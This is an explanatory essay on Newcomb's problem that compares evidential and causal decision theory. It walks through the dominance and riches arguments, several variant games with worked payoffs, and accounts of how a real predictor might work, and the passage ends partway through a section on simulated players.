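# Choosing when your choice may be correlated with outcomes it does not cause

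## How can a choice be correlated with something it does not cause?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure how things will turn out. Usually what matters is what each act would cause, as when a driver brakes to stop the car. But a choice can also be correlated with an outcome it does not cause. A good judge of character may have predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction. A trait of the agent may cause both the choice and the outcome. Or another person who reasons similarly may be about to make the same choice. Such a dependence is called a hidden link when the agent cannot observe it and may not be sure it exists. Philosophers have disagreed for more than half a century about how much weight an agent should give to such correlations, and most of the debate has been about a single example.

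### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record studied the player and forecast the choice. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

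| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, so decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing. Yet nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick's example brings two standard principles into conflict, that of choosing the dominant act and that of choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

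Small changes to the story would turn it into an ordinary decision, so the conditions need some care. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) lists those he thinks most writers would accept. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The player gets ample time to think, and perhaps to reach a new view, only after the boxes are filled. The player cares only about the money from this one round, and so has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

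Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who one-box and people who two-box, not just accurate overall. Suppose 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. The forecasts are right 99% of the time, but every opaque box is empty, so one-boxing is no evidence that the box contains a million.

### Credence, expected utility and correlation

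A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and betting gives it a concrete meaning. Titelbaum explains in *Decision Theory* that a bet that pays $1 if a proposition is true, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value in dollars equal to the agent's credence in the proposition. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow would value such a bet on rain at 70 cents.

Expected utility extends the idea from bets to acts. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much the agent values it, then averages the utilities, weighting each by the outcome's probability. Choosing which probability to use is difficult because it may vary with the act. One candidate is the conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A) and defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A) when P(A) is not zero. Roughly, it is the credence the agent would have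 in S on learning that it was going to do A.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies these probabilities to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying would spoil her fun for nothing whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, and her utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

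Conditional probability serves the student well because studying helps her pass. But it can also reflect a correlation between two events when neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a coin of unknown bias to separate evidence from influence. If the coin lands heads, a sensible observer becomes more confident that the next toss will land heads too. The coin's bias affects both tosses, but the first toss does not affect the second.

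Statisticians make the same distinction using population averages. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares the association between smoking and well-being with the causal effect of smoking on well-being. The association is the difference in average well-being between people who smoke and people who don't. The causal effect is the difference in average well-being between a world where an outside intervention makes everybody smoke and one where it makes everybody abstain. When a common factor influences both smoking and well-being, the association can differ from the causal effect, which statisticians call confounding.

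### Where a hidden link can come from

A choice can be correlated with an earlier event because someone predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. In a version of the puzzle that Gallow tells in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, an evil genius scanned a person's brain years ago and wrote a large cheque only if she expected that person to hand her £1,000 today. Her forecasts are right only about 60% of the time, but that is enough to make paying her evidence that she wrote the cheque.

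A choice can be correlated with an outcome because both have a common cause, even if nobody predicts the choice. If a gene gave people both a taste for smoking and a tendency to develop cancer, smoking would be a sign of cancer even if tobacco were harmless. Gallow gives the similar example of a Calvinist, who sees resisting temptation as evidence of being predestined for heaven, while believing that God decided the matter long ago and that no present act can change it.

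The correlation may also come from another agent who reasons the same way. A voter who decides to go to the polls gains evidence that like-minded supporters of the same candidate will go too, even though the decision does not influence them. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem requires only that the million depend on a process that the agent cannot influence and whose result could warrant a prediction of the choice. Nobody has to make the prediction, and the process could run before, during or after the choice. Lewis's main example is a simulation that puts a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position, as in a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. That person may be a poor replica, but Lewis noted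 that even a poor replica can have some predictive power.

These sources overlap, because the natural explanation for a predictor's success is a common cause. Something about the player, already present when the predictor looked, shaped both the prediction and the later choice. Sjölander's causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has this form. Arrows run from the player's background traits to the prediction and, separately, towards the choice, but none runs from the choice to the earlier prediction. Sjölander adds an arrow to the prediction from the player's own theory of how to decide, because a good predictor might detect traces of that theory in eye movements, body language or neural activity.

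The link may be causal after all, in a way the agent has failed to see. For example, the opaque box might have a trapdoor through which an assistant removes the million when the player reaches for the second box. Two-boxing would then cause the player to lose the million, and there would be no puzzle. Gallow reports a more philosophical version of this suggestion from Huw Price and Yang Liu, who hold that facts about causation rest on facts about what it is rational to do to get what one wants. If one-boxing is an effective way to get the million, they argue, the player should regard it as causing the earlier prediction. On that account, Newcomb's problem involves backward causation. Most writers stipulate that it does not, so people who use the same name for the problem are sometimes discussing different decisions.

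### Two ways of valuing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It weights each outcome O by its conditional probability given the act A, and multiplies by V(O), the value of that outcome to the agent:

EDT value of A = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

The sign Σ means that the products for all the possible outcomes are added together. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act it expects to bring about the best results, ignoring correlations that the act does not cause. The sum keeps its shape and the probability changes:

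CDT value of A = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O)

Stalnaker proposed the causal formula with Newcomb's problem in mind in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), a short note he wrote in May 1972. He reasoned that an agent may take an act as evidence for some state without believing that the act influences it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and drew the now familiar contrast between the two theories.

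The two probabilities correspond to two kinds of supposing, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with an example from the Second World War. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since he used none. But if history had gone differently and Germany had had them, he would probably have used them. The first supposition fits a new fact into everything already known, as conditional probability does. The second changes one thing and follows the consequences, as the causal formula requires. In the notation of causal modelling, the act in the second case is do(a), meaning that an intervention sets it from outside and cuts the influence of its usual causes.

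Stalnaker's formula can misvalue options whose outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns at most $1 on a coin toss. If nobody takes the bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. In that case, "if the bet were taken, the loss would be $99" and "if the bet were taken, the loss would be $100" are both untrue. Each gets probability zero, so the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it.

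Lewis's version, published in 1981, avoids the problem by moving the causal information into the states of the world. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. Where chance is involved, K can specify the odds that each act would produce instead of a definite result. The formula becomes:

CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

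Here P(K) is the agent's unconditional credence in K, which does not suppose that the agent does A. Lewis insisted on this because weighting by P(K | A) would let the act's value as evidence back into the calculation. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula and the earlier one agree whenever there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about.

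### A predictor who is right 99% of the time

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike, and let the value of an outcome be its amount in dollars. For an evidential agent, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and two-boxing makes it 1% likely:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

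One-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $979,000. A causal agent who is sure that the choice cannot affect the boxes weighs two dependency hypotheses. Either the million is there whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever the agent does. Let p be the agent's unconditional credence that the million is there.

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

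Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability p the agent assigns to the box being full. An agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty compares $501,000 with $500,000. One who expects to two-box, and so expects an empty box, has a p of about 0.01 and compares $11,000 with $10,000. The predictor's accuracy can affect what a causal agent expects to find, but not the difference between the two acts. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without consensus over which calculation should guide the player.

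### When the link itself is in doubt

Both calculations take the set-up for granted. Neal explicitly requires that the players have such strong evidence about the arrangement and the predictor's accuracy that they ignore any chance of being mistaken. That is reasonable in a thought experiment meant to isolate one disagreement, but it leaves out a question that John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, raised on first reading about the puzzle, which is how likely it is that such a being exists. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has written that no real person has ever faced Newcomb's problem or ever will. Neal disagrees, and describes predictors that need only present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns. Even so, he gives his players the information about accuracy that makes the problem well defined.

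In a less clear-cut case from Stalnaker's letter, a man deciding whether to smoke thinks two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer are equally likely. One is that smoking causes cancer. The other is that a genetic tendency to cancer goes along with a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. The man has no independent way to find out whether he has that disposition. Stalnaker added that a single correlation can have causal and non-causal parts, which can reinforce each other or cancel out.

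This kind of uncertainty matters to both causal and evidential agents. A player who suspects a trapdoor must consider a third dependency hypothesis, on which the million stays only if the player leaves the second box alone. If the player gives that hypothesis enough credence, CDT also favours one-boxing. For an evidential agent, the act is weaker evidence if the link may not exist or may be much weaker than advertised. In real cases, an agent is often unsure whether there is a link, how strong it is, and whether the choice affects the outcome or both depend on some shared source. The practical question is whether such an agent should act as though the link existed.

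## Is a correlation without causation a reason to act?

Suppose the player is certain that the predictor is 99% accurate about both kinds of player, and that nothing the player does can change what is in the opaque box. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree on every fact of this case but give opposite advice. Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to decisive.

### The dominance argument

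The main argument for two-boxing has four steps:

1. The opaque box is already either full or empty, and the choice has no influence on which.
2. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either state.
3. An agent should choose an act that does better than the alternative in every state.
4. So the player should take both boxes.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it needs no probabilities. But step 3 is wrong as it stands. The same principle misled the student who saw no point in studying. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. It is probabilistically independent if learning of the act would not change the agent's credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence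 on whether the state obtains.

| Are the states independent of the acts? | Logically | Probabilistically | Causally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student: pass or fail | Yes | No | No |
| Newcomb player: full or empty box | Yes | No | Yes |

Logical independence is too weak a requirement, since the student's bad reasoning meets it. The student's case and Newcomb's problem differ only in the last column, causal independence. If causal independence is enough, the dominance argument works in Newcomb's problem. If the states must also be probabilistically independent of the choice, it fails there for the same reason it fails for the student.

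Evidentialists can accept dominance reasoning and apply it to states that meet their own requirement. Because the predictor is equally accurate about everyone, the forecast is 99% likely to be right whatever the player does. Dividing the possibilities that way gives a different table:

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

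Now neither act dominates, and one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. A causalist will object that these states depend causally on the act, because once the predictor has filled the boxes, the player's choice makes the forecast right or wrong. So the four steps show that two-boxing follows if causal independence is the kind that matters, but they do not show that it is.

The same textbook chapter has a second argument that addresses this gap. The player has a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the player. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The player therefore knows the advice in advance, and could follow it without looking at the signal, or even if the friend did not exist. In most hard decisions an agent can only guess what a fully informed adviser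 would recommend, but here the player knows the adviser would say to take both boxes, while EDT recommends taking only the opaque one.

Evidentialists agree that a player who has seen the contents should take both boxes, which commits them to some odd behaviour. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers a player who can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. If the predictor is 90% accurate, an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between the $900,000 she expects from taking only the opaque box without looking and the $101,000 she expects from looking and then taking both.

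An evidentialist can defend refusing to look by saying that looking is evidence of a bad outcome, since a player who looks will take both boxes and the predictor probably foresaw that. The friend's advice compares the acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, as causal decision theory does. The example makes that approach attractive and shows the consequences of rejecting it, but an evidentialist can accept those consequences without contradicting herself.

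### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers defend their choice by pointing to its results. Wells imagines two agents who face Newcomb's problem every month. Each time, they believe it is a one-off decision and remember nothing of earlier rounds. Eva follows EDT and always one-boxes. Casey follows CDT and always two-boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey $101,000.

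The simplest version of this argument is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximise expected return. Wells objects that the second premise assumes the conclusion, because the expected return here uses probabilities conditional on the act and so is just the act's evidential value. Wells prefers to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem reliably end up richer than people who follow CDT, and on this reading the best explanation is that EDT is the better guide to action.

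Causalists explain the gap differently, with a reply that goes back to Gibbard and Harper and that both Lewis and the philosopher James Joyce endorsed. In *Why Aincha Rich* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational and there was no million to be had by the time they chose. The textbook chapter draws a comparison with air travel, where business-class passengers are generally richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich.

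Wells strengthens the reply with a variant called Bluecomb. An observer looks at the players' eyes and puts the million in the opaque box only for those judged to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and makes $1,000,000 each time. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but gives up $1,000 every time, so Blue's wealth doesn't show that Blue chooses better. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works by scanning for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, then Eva resembles Blue, because she too is rich thanks to a trait the predictor happened to reward.

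The comparison is imperfect, as Wells acknowledges in a footnote. Players in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT also recommends two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem the player doesn't know what the scan found, and the choice is evidence about it. Bluecomb does show that one agent can end up richer than another without being more rational. But concluding that Eva was merely lucky requires counting everything an agent cannot causally influence as part of her luck. Wells does this by identifying an agent's circumstances with Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which an evidentialist has no reason to accept.

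The same difficulty affects a proposal in the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*. Chloe, a two-boxer, protests that it is unfair to compare her winnings with those of Erica, a one-boxer, because Erica had more money in front of her. Chloe ends up treating the wealth an agent creates, rather than the wealth the agent accumulates, as the sign of rational choice. By that standard, Casey beats Eva by $1,000 a round. But creating wealth is a causal notion, so the standard favours CDT from the start.

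Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, disputes the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. Ahmed adapts Harry Frankfurt's free will cases, in which a bystander would intervene if someone were about to make the wrong choice, but never needs to. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or one marked M, which by itself pays nothing. A chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that always precedes a decision to press M and sometimes precedes a decision to press O. If the chip detects the pattern, a man named Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The chip doesn't detect the pattern, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

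Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to press M, since nobody was interfering with the choice. Black had also made sure that Jones could not press M without receiving the million, so Jones had an opportunity to get the million. If this is right, people who think that Frankfurt's bystander removes opportunities cannot also defend two-boxing by saying that the million was never available. A two-boxer could deny that the bystander removes opportunities. Or, in an objection that Ahmed considers, Jones might say that without the pattern there was never an opportunity to press M. In either case, the causalist reply depends on a contested theory of what people are able to do.

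### A game with a fair coin

Comparing incomes seems reasonable when everyone gets the same opportunities. Lewis looked for a case in which evidentialists would predictably end up poorer and concluded that there wasn't one, but Wells claims to have found one.

A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The player must either buy the box for $3,000 or take the same box for free. Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and sets a light. The light goes on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take the box for free. It stays off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to buy. In the other two cases, the predictor sets the light by tossing another coin. The player can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

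Casey looks at the light but ignores it. She takes the box for free because paying for it cannot change what is inside. She averages $1,000 a round, which is half of $6,000 minus half of $4,000.

Eva's reasoning is stranger. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong, and that the light is on. If Eva buys, the predictor must have expected her to, and with that forecast an invoice would have left the light off. So buying would mean that the box holds the cheque and that she gains $3,000. Taking it for free would mean the opposite forecast, which leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off. Her expected results are:

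| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light is on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Before she knows about the light | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |

Under EDT, she should buy no matter what the light shows. But before she looks, her choice is no evidence about a fair coin toss, and she would much rather take the box for free. She foresees that she will buy if she looks, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 a round on average. Wells derives the same choices with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

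In this case, nobody reserved the cheques for causalists, and Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT gives her bad advice. One objection is that Eva loses money only because she cannot bind herself in advance. If she could bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free, she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey cannot bind herself either and still ends up richer, so their shared inability can't explain the difference.

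Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a decision problem in which the claim is true. He finds four possible problems in the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all of them. He also gives a case meant to show causalists doing worse with the same opportunities. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson summarises the central complaint, that the comparison is not like for like because Eva and Casey have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee. Eva knows that she will later choose as an evidentialist, and Casey knows that she won't.

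Weatherson points out that this complaint applies equally to the original argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, Eva expects a full box and Casey expects an empty one, because each knows how she will choose. If that kind of difference makes it unfair to compare their incomes in Wells's example, it is also unfair to compare them in Newcomb's problem. That seems right, so Wells's example challenges only evidentialists who rely on the riches argument. Others can accept that Eva ends up poorer in the example and deny that this shows she chose badly.

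### When riches depend on an irrelevant payoff

Weatherson's own example avoids the complaint about evidence. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result and announces Up or Down. Demon, who cannot see the coin but has predicted Chooser's strategy almost perfectly, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Demon simply wants to guess correctly. Chooser's payoffs are:

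| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads, but they disagree about tails. If Demon has correctly predicted Up for both results, Demon learns nothing about the coin from the announcement and guesses at random, so Chooser expects 34. If Demon has correctly predicted Down after tails, the announcement reveals how the coin landed, and Chooser gets 44. EDT therefore recommends Down after tails. But a player who follows EDT always lets Demon identify the coin, and so gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

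A causal theory that Gallow proposed in 2020 recommends Up after tails because Up's payoffs under the two possible predictions total 74, while Down's total 66. If a player always says Up, Demon can only guess, so the four possible payoffs for Up are equally likely and average 127. By the standard of the riches argument, this theory does much better than EDT.

If the payoff of 400 is reduced to 50, neither player changes strategy, but the follower of Gallow's theory now averages 39.5 while the evidentialist still averages 42. The ranking reverses because of a payoff available only after heads, when the two theories agree. Weatherson argues that average riches measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, whereas followers of EDT and of Gallow's theory both judge an act by what can still happen. An evidentialist who uses average riches to criticise CDT is applying a standard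 that is not part of EDT.

Weatherson presents this as an objection to the riches argument, not to EDT. It doesn't support CDT as a whole either, since some causal theories agree with EDT about what to do after tails. Weatherson also exempts theories that do not judge acts by their remaining consequences, such as the functional decision theory defended by Levinstein and Soares.

### What does it mean for a theory to perform well?

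Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. To define it, Sjölander uses structural equation models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and of an independent term for everything the model leaves out. An agent is one complete setting of these independent terms, and a population is a probability distribution over the settings. To represent an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and works out what follows. Sjölander adds variables for the decision theory a person follows and for the person's own model of the situation, which may be wrong.

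This makes it possible to say what is being compared. EDT goes by the association between acts and utility and CDT by the causal effect, so using either as the test would decide the contest in advance. Both measures also evaluate acts, while a theory may lead different people to different acts. To evaluate a theory, one has to vary the theory itself, either for one person or for a whole population. Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker deciding how people should learn to make decisions, and measures performance as

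E(U(d)) = the average utility if everyone followed decision theory d.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which agents maximise their own expected utility, rather than the population average, under an intervention on the act. Suppose smoking would be better for 60% of people and abstaining for the other 40%, and each person gets a utility of 1 from their better act and 0 from the other. If everyone followed CDT as Sjölander defines it, they would all smoke and average utility would be 0.6. The average would rise to 1 if everyone instead followed personal decision theory and judged their own case correctly.

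Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal on this measure, and that CDT does at least as well as EDT, if people's models are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. The assumption of correct models strongly favors personal decision theory, because an agent with a correct model of her own case knows exactly what each act would bring her. Sjölander also suspects that some authors already understand CDT as being about the agent's own prospects, which would make personal decision theory less of a departure for them.

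Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may be able to detect which theory a player follows. Let c be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the same probability if everyone follows EDT. The average payoffs are:

CDT: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − c)

EDT: $1,000,000 × (1 − e)

CDT does better than EDT only if c − e is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If teaching people EDT made the predictor even one percentage point less likely to expect two-boxing, it would raise their average winnings by $9,000. Personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing, and Sjölander assumes the predictor treats its followers like CDT followers, so both groups earn the same.

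We can't infer the size of this effect from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor who relied on age and education, like the statistical predictors Neal describes, might be accurate only because those traits influence which theory people follow. Teaching everyone EDT would not change their age or education, so the forecasts would stay the same and each new one-boxer would lose $1,000. The past winnings of people like Eva therefore show only an association between following EDT and being richer. To know whether teaching EDT would make people richer, a policy-maker would need the causal effect.

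Even a clear answer for the policy-maker would not settle what a player should do once the boxes are full, because changing one's theory then cannot change the forecast. Applying that answer to the player requires assuming that the rational act is whatever the best theory to have would recommend. Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which looks for theories that are effective at bringing about what matters, shows how far that assumption can lead. According to a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, applying the approach to people's dispositions to choose supports one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, although EDT and CDT both recommend taking the visible $1,000.

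### Where philosophers stand

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give professional philosophers' answers to the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and most of the rest gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

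Specialists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The difference may be due to their familiarity with the arguments, their training, or the kind of person who takes up the subject, and the group is small. The figures also don't directly measure support for CDT, because the survey asked how many boxes to take, not which decision theory respondents accepted. Some philosophers, including Ellery Eells, have tried to show that EDT also recommends two-boxing.

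## Does it matter how the link arises?

So far we have assumed that the predictor is accurate without explaining how it could be. The explanation matters because some mechanisms would make the player's choice one of the causes of what is in the box, and then CDT recommends one-boxing too.

### Could there be such a predictor?

Some philosophers doubt that any mechanism fits the puzzle. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" could satisfy everything that readers naturally take the puzzle to specify. He allowed that a choice able to influence the past would justify one-boxing, but considered this an extravagant assumption. If the player's existing character already determines the choice, he thought it pointless to ask what the player should do.

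José Luis Bermúdez has a narrower doubt, about whether realistic cases are Newcomb problems. He counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez thinks that in realistic cases the player could gather all the readily available evidence about the prediction before choosing. The act would then provide no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. Bermúdez challenges anyone who disagrees to describe a case in full and explain how a rational player could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires.

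Neal responds to the challenge, starting with a condition that writers often leave unstated. If the predictor is right about, say, 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers, each player must think that this figure applies to her, given everything she knows about herself and how her deliberation has gone so far. Players must also differ in how they reason, because if they were all perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice and prediction would be trivial.

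A story Neal takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger shows how the condition about self-knowledge can fail. On a game show, the predictor Cassandra asks a contestant only one question, whether the contestant is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, knowing that nearly all such students take both boxes. Before choosing, she can work out that her opaque box is empty, so taking the visible money is the right choice under both EDT and CDT.

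### Prediction from ordinary statistics

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so it would be surprising if they were all equally likely to one-box. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. As shares of the whole population, that gives:

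| | Would one-box | Would two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 4% | 76% |
| Smaller group | 11% | 9% |

The obvious rule is to predict the majority choice in each group. It gets 11 of every 15 one-boxers right (73%) and 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89%). To make the two figures equal, the predictor can also forecast one-boxing for a randomly chosen fraction p of the larger group:

Accuracy for one-boxers: (11 + 4p) / 15

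Accuracy for two-boxers: 76 × (1 − p) / 85

The two are equal when p is about 0.139, and the predictor is then 77% accurate about everyone. EDT and CDT disagree at any accuracy above 50.05%. The same method would reach 94% in a population where all the one-boxers came from one tenth of the people, and 40% of that tenth one-boxed.

The predictor has to estimate these proportions by observing people who think they are playing for real, since answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what people would actually do. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that lies to trial players about its record, watches what they do, and adjusts the accuracy it claims until the data support it, so that the figure it gives later players is true.

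A 1992 experiment suggests that the idea is workable. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. Afterwards, the psychologists found a simple rule based on the earlier answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal cautions that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

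Neal shows that a player should believe the predictor's advertised accuracy applies to her if she has no relevant private information and doesn't know her own category, which is plausible when the category depends on brain volume or gene variants. Knowing her category may make only a modest difference if she has no idea how its members tend to choose. For example, suppose the predictor is 70% accurate and uses two categories, covering 80% and 20% of people. In Neal's calculation, a player should think the prediction is 72% likely to be right if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller one.

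Private knowledge is a greater threat. A player who knows she has a trait that only a fifth of people share, but not how it affects their choices, might put the figure at 56%. If she had a stronger belief about people like her, the condition could fail. Neal accepts that only an experiment could show whether his scheme would work, and that nobody is likely to run one. For his purposes, it is enough that the scheme is easy to imagine and involves nothing fantastic.

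This answers Mackie well for moderately accurate predictors. It answers Bermúdez only if players don't know how the predictor classified them, but a predictor can arrange that by keeping its categories secret.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal argues that people facing these statistical predictors should take both boxes. To support this, he introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and fills either every opaque box or none. Suppose players know that the share of one-boxers in their population is either 80% or 20%, but not which. The boxes are full if it is 80%. A player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and herself typical, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she one-boxes, the probability that the boxes are full is:

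(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if you two-box, the opaque boxes are 80% likely to be empty, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in their opaque box, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer. One-boxers can therefore hardly defend their choice here by arguing that one-boxers end up richer.

The question arises again if we compare several populations. Imagine many cities of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and full boxes, and half with 20% one-boxers and empty boxes. Most one-boxers live in the cities with full boxes, so one-boxers average $800,000 overall, while two-boxers average $201,000. Neal notices the same pattern among groups playing a prisoner's dilemma, and replies that nobody can control which group they belong to. Causalists will agree, but evidentialists never claimed to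 have that control.

Neal also argues from what the player would do with more information. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, diet, reading and family ties. A predictor achieves 80% accuracy there using church membership, library loans, bowling scores or something else that the player can't identify. Neal thinks that if she learned exactly how her background had shaped both her choice and the forecast, she would clearly do best to take both boxes. Because he thinks this holds for every possible explanation, he concludes that she should take both even without knowing which one is correct. He suspects that people take only one box because the real causes are too complicated to picture, whereas a single lesion that causes both smoking and cancer is easy to picture.

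Ahmed had already rejected this kind of inference. The player takes her act to be a sign of what is in the box only until she learns the causes, so he regards her choices before and after as different decisions, which may have different answers. Neal's examples don't show that an evidentialist must treat the two decisions alike, though they do make two-boxing feel natural and remove the excuse that the problem is too bizarre for intuition to guide us.

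### The player may be the simulation

Neal argues that ordinary statistics would not be enough for near-perfect prediction. A choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99% of the time, the predictor would need to measure the player's brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings before filling the box. Present technology is far from able to do this, and it may never be possible, partly because quantum mechanics rules out exact copies of unknown physical states.

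Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A good enough simulation of the player would then be conscious, and its experience would be indistinguishable from hers, so while she deliberates she can't tell whether she is the person in the room or the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed this possibility in 2005 and Neal in 2006, but the new paper works out the decision in more detail.

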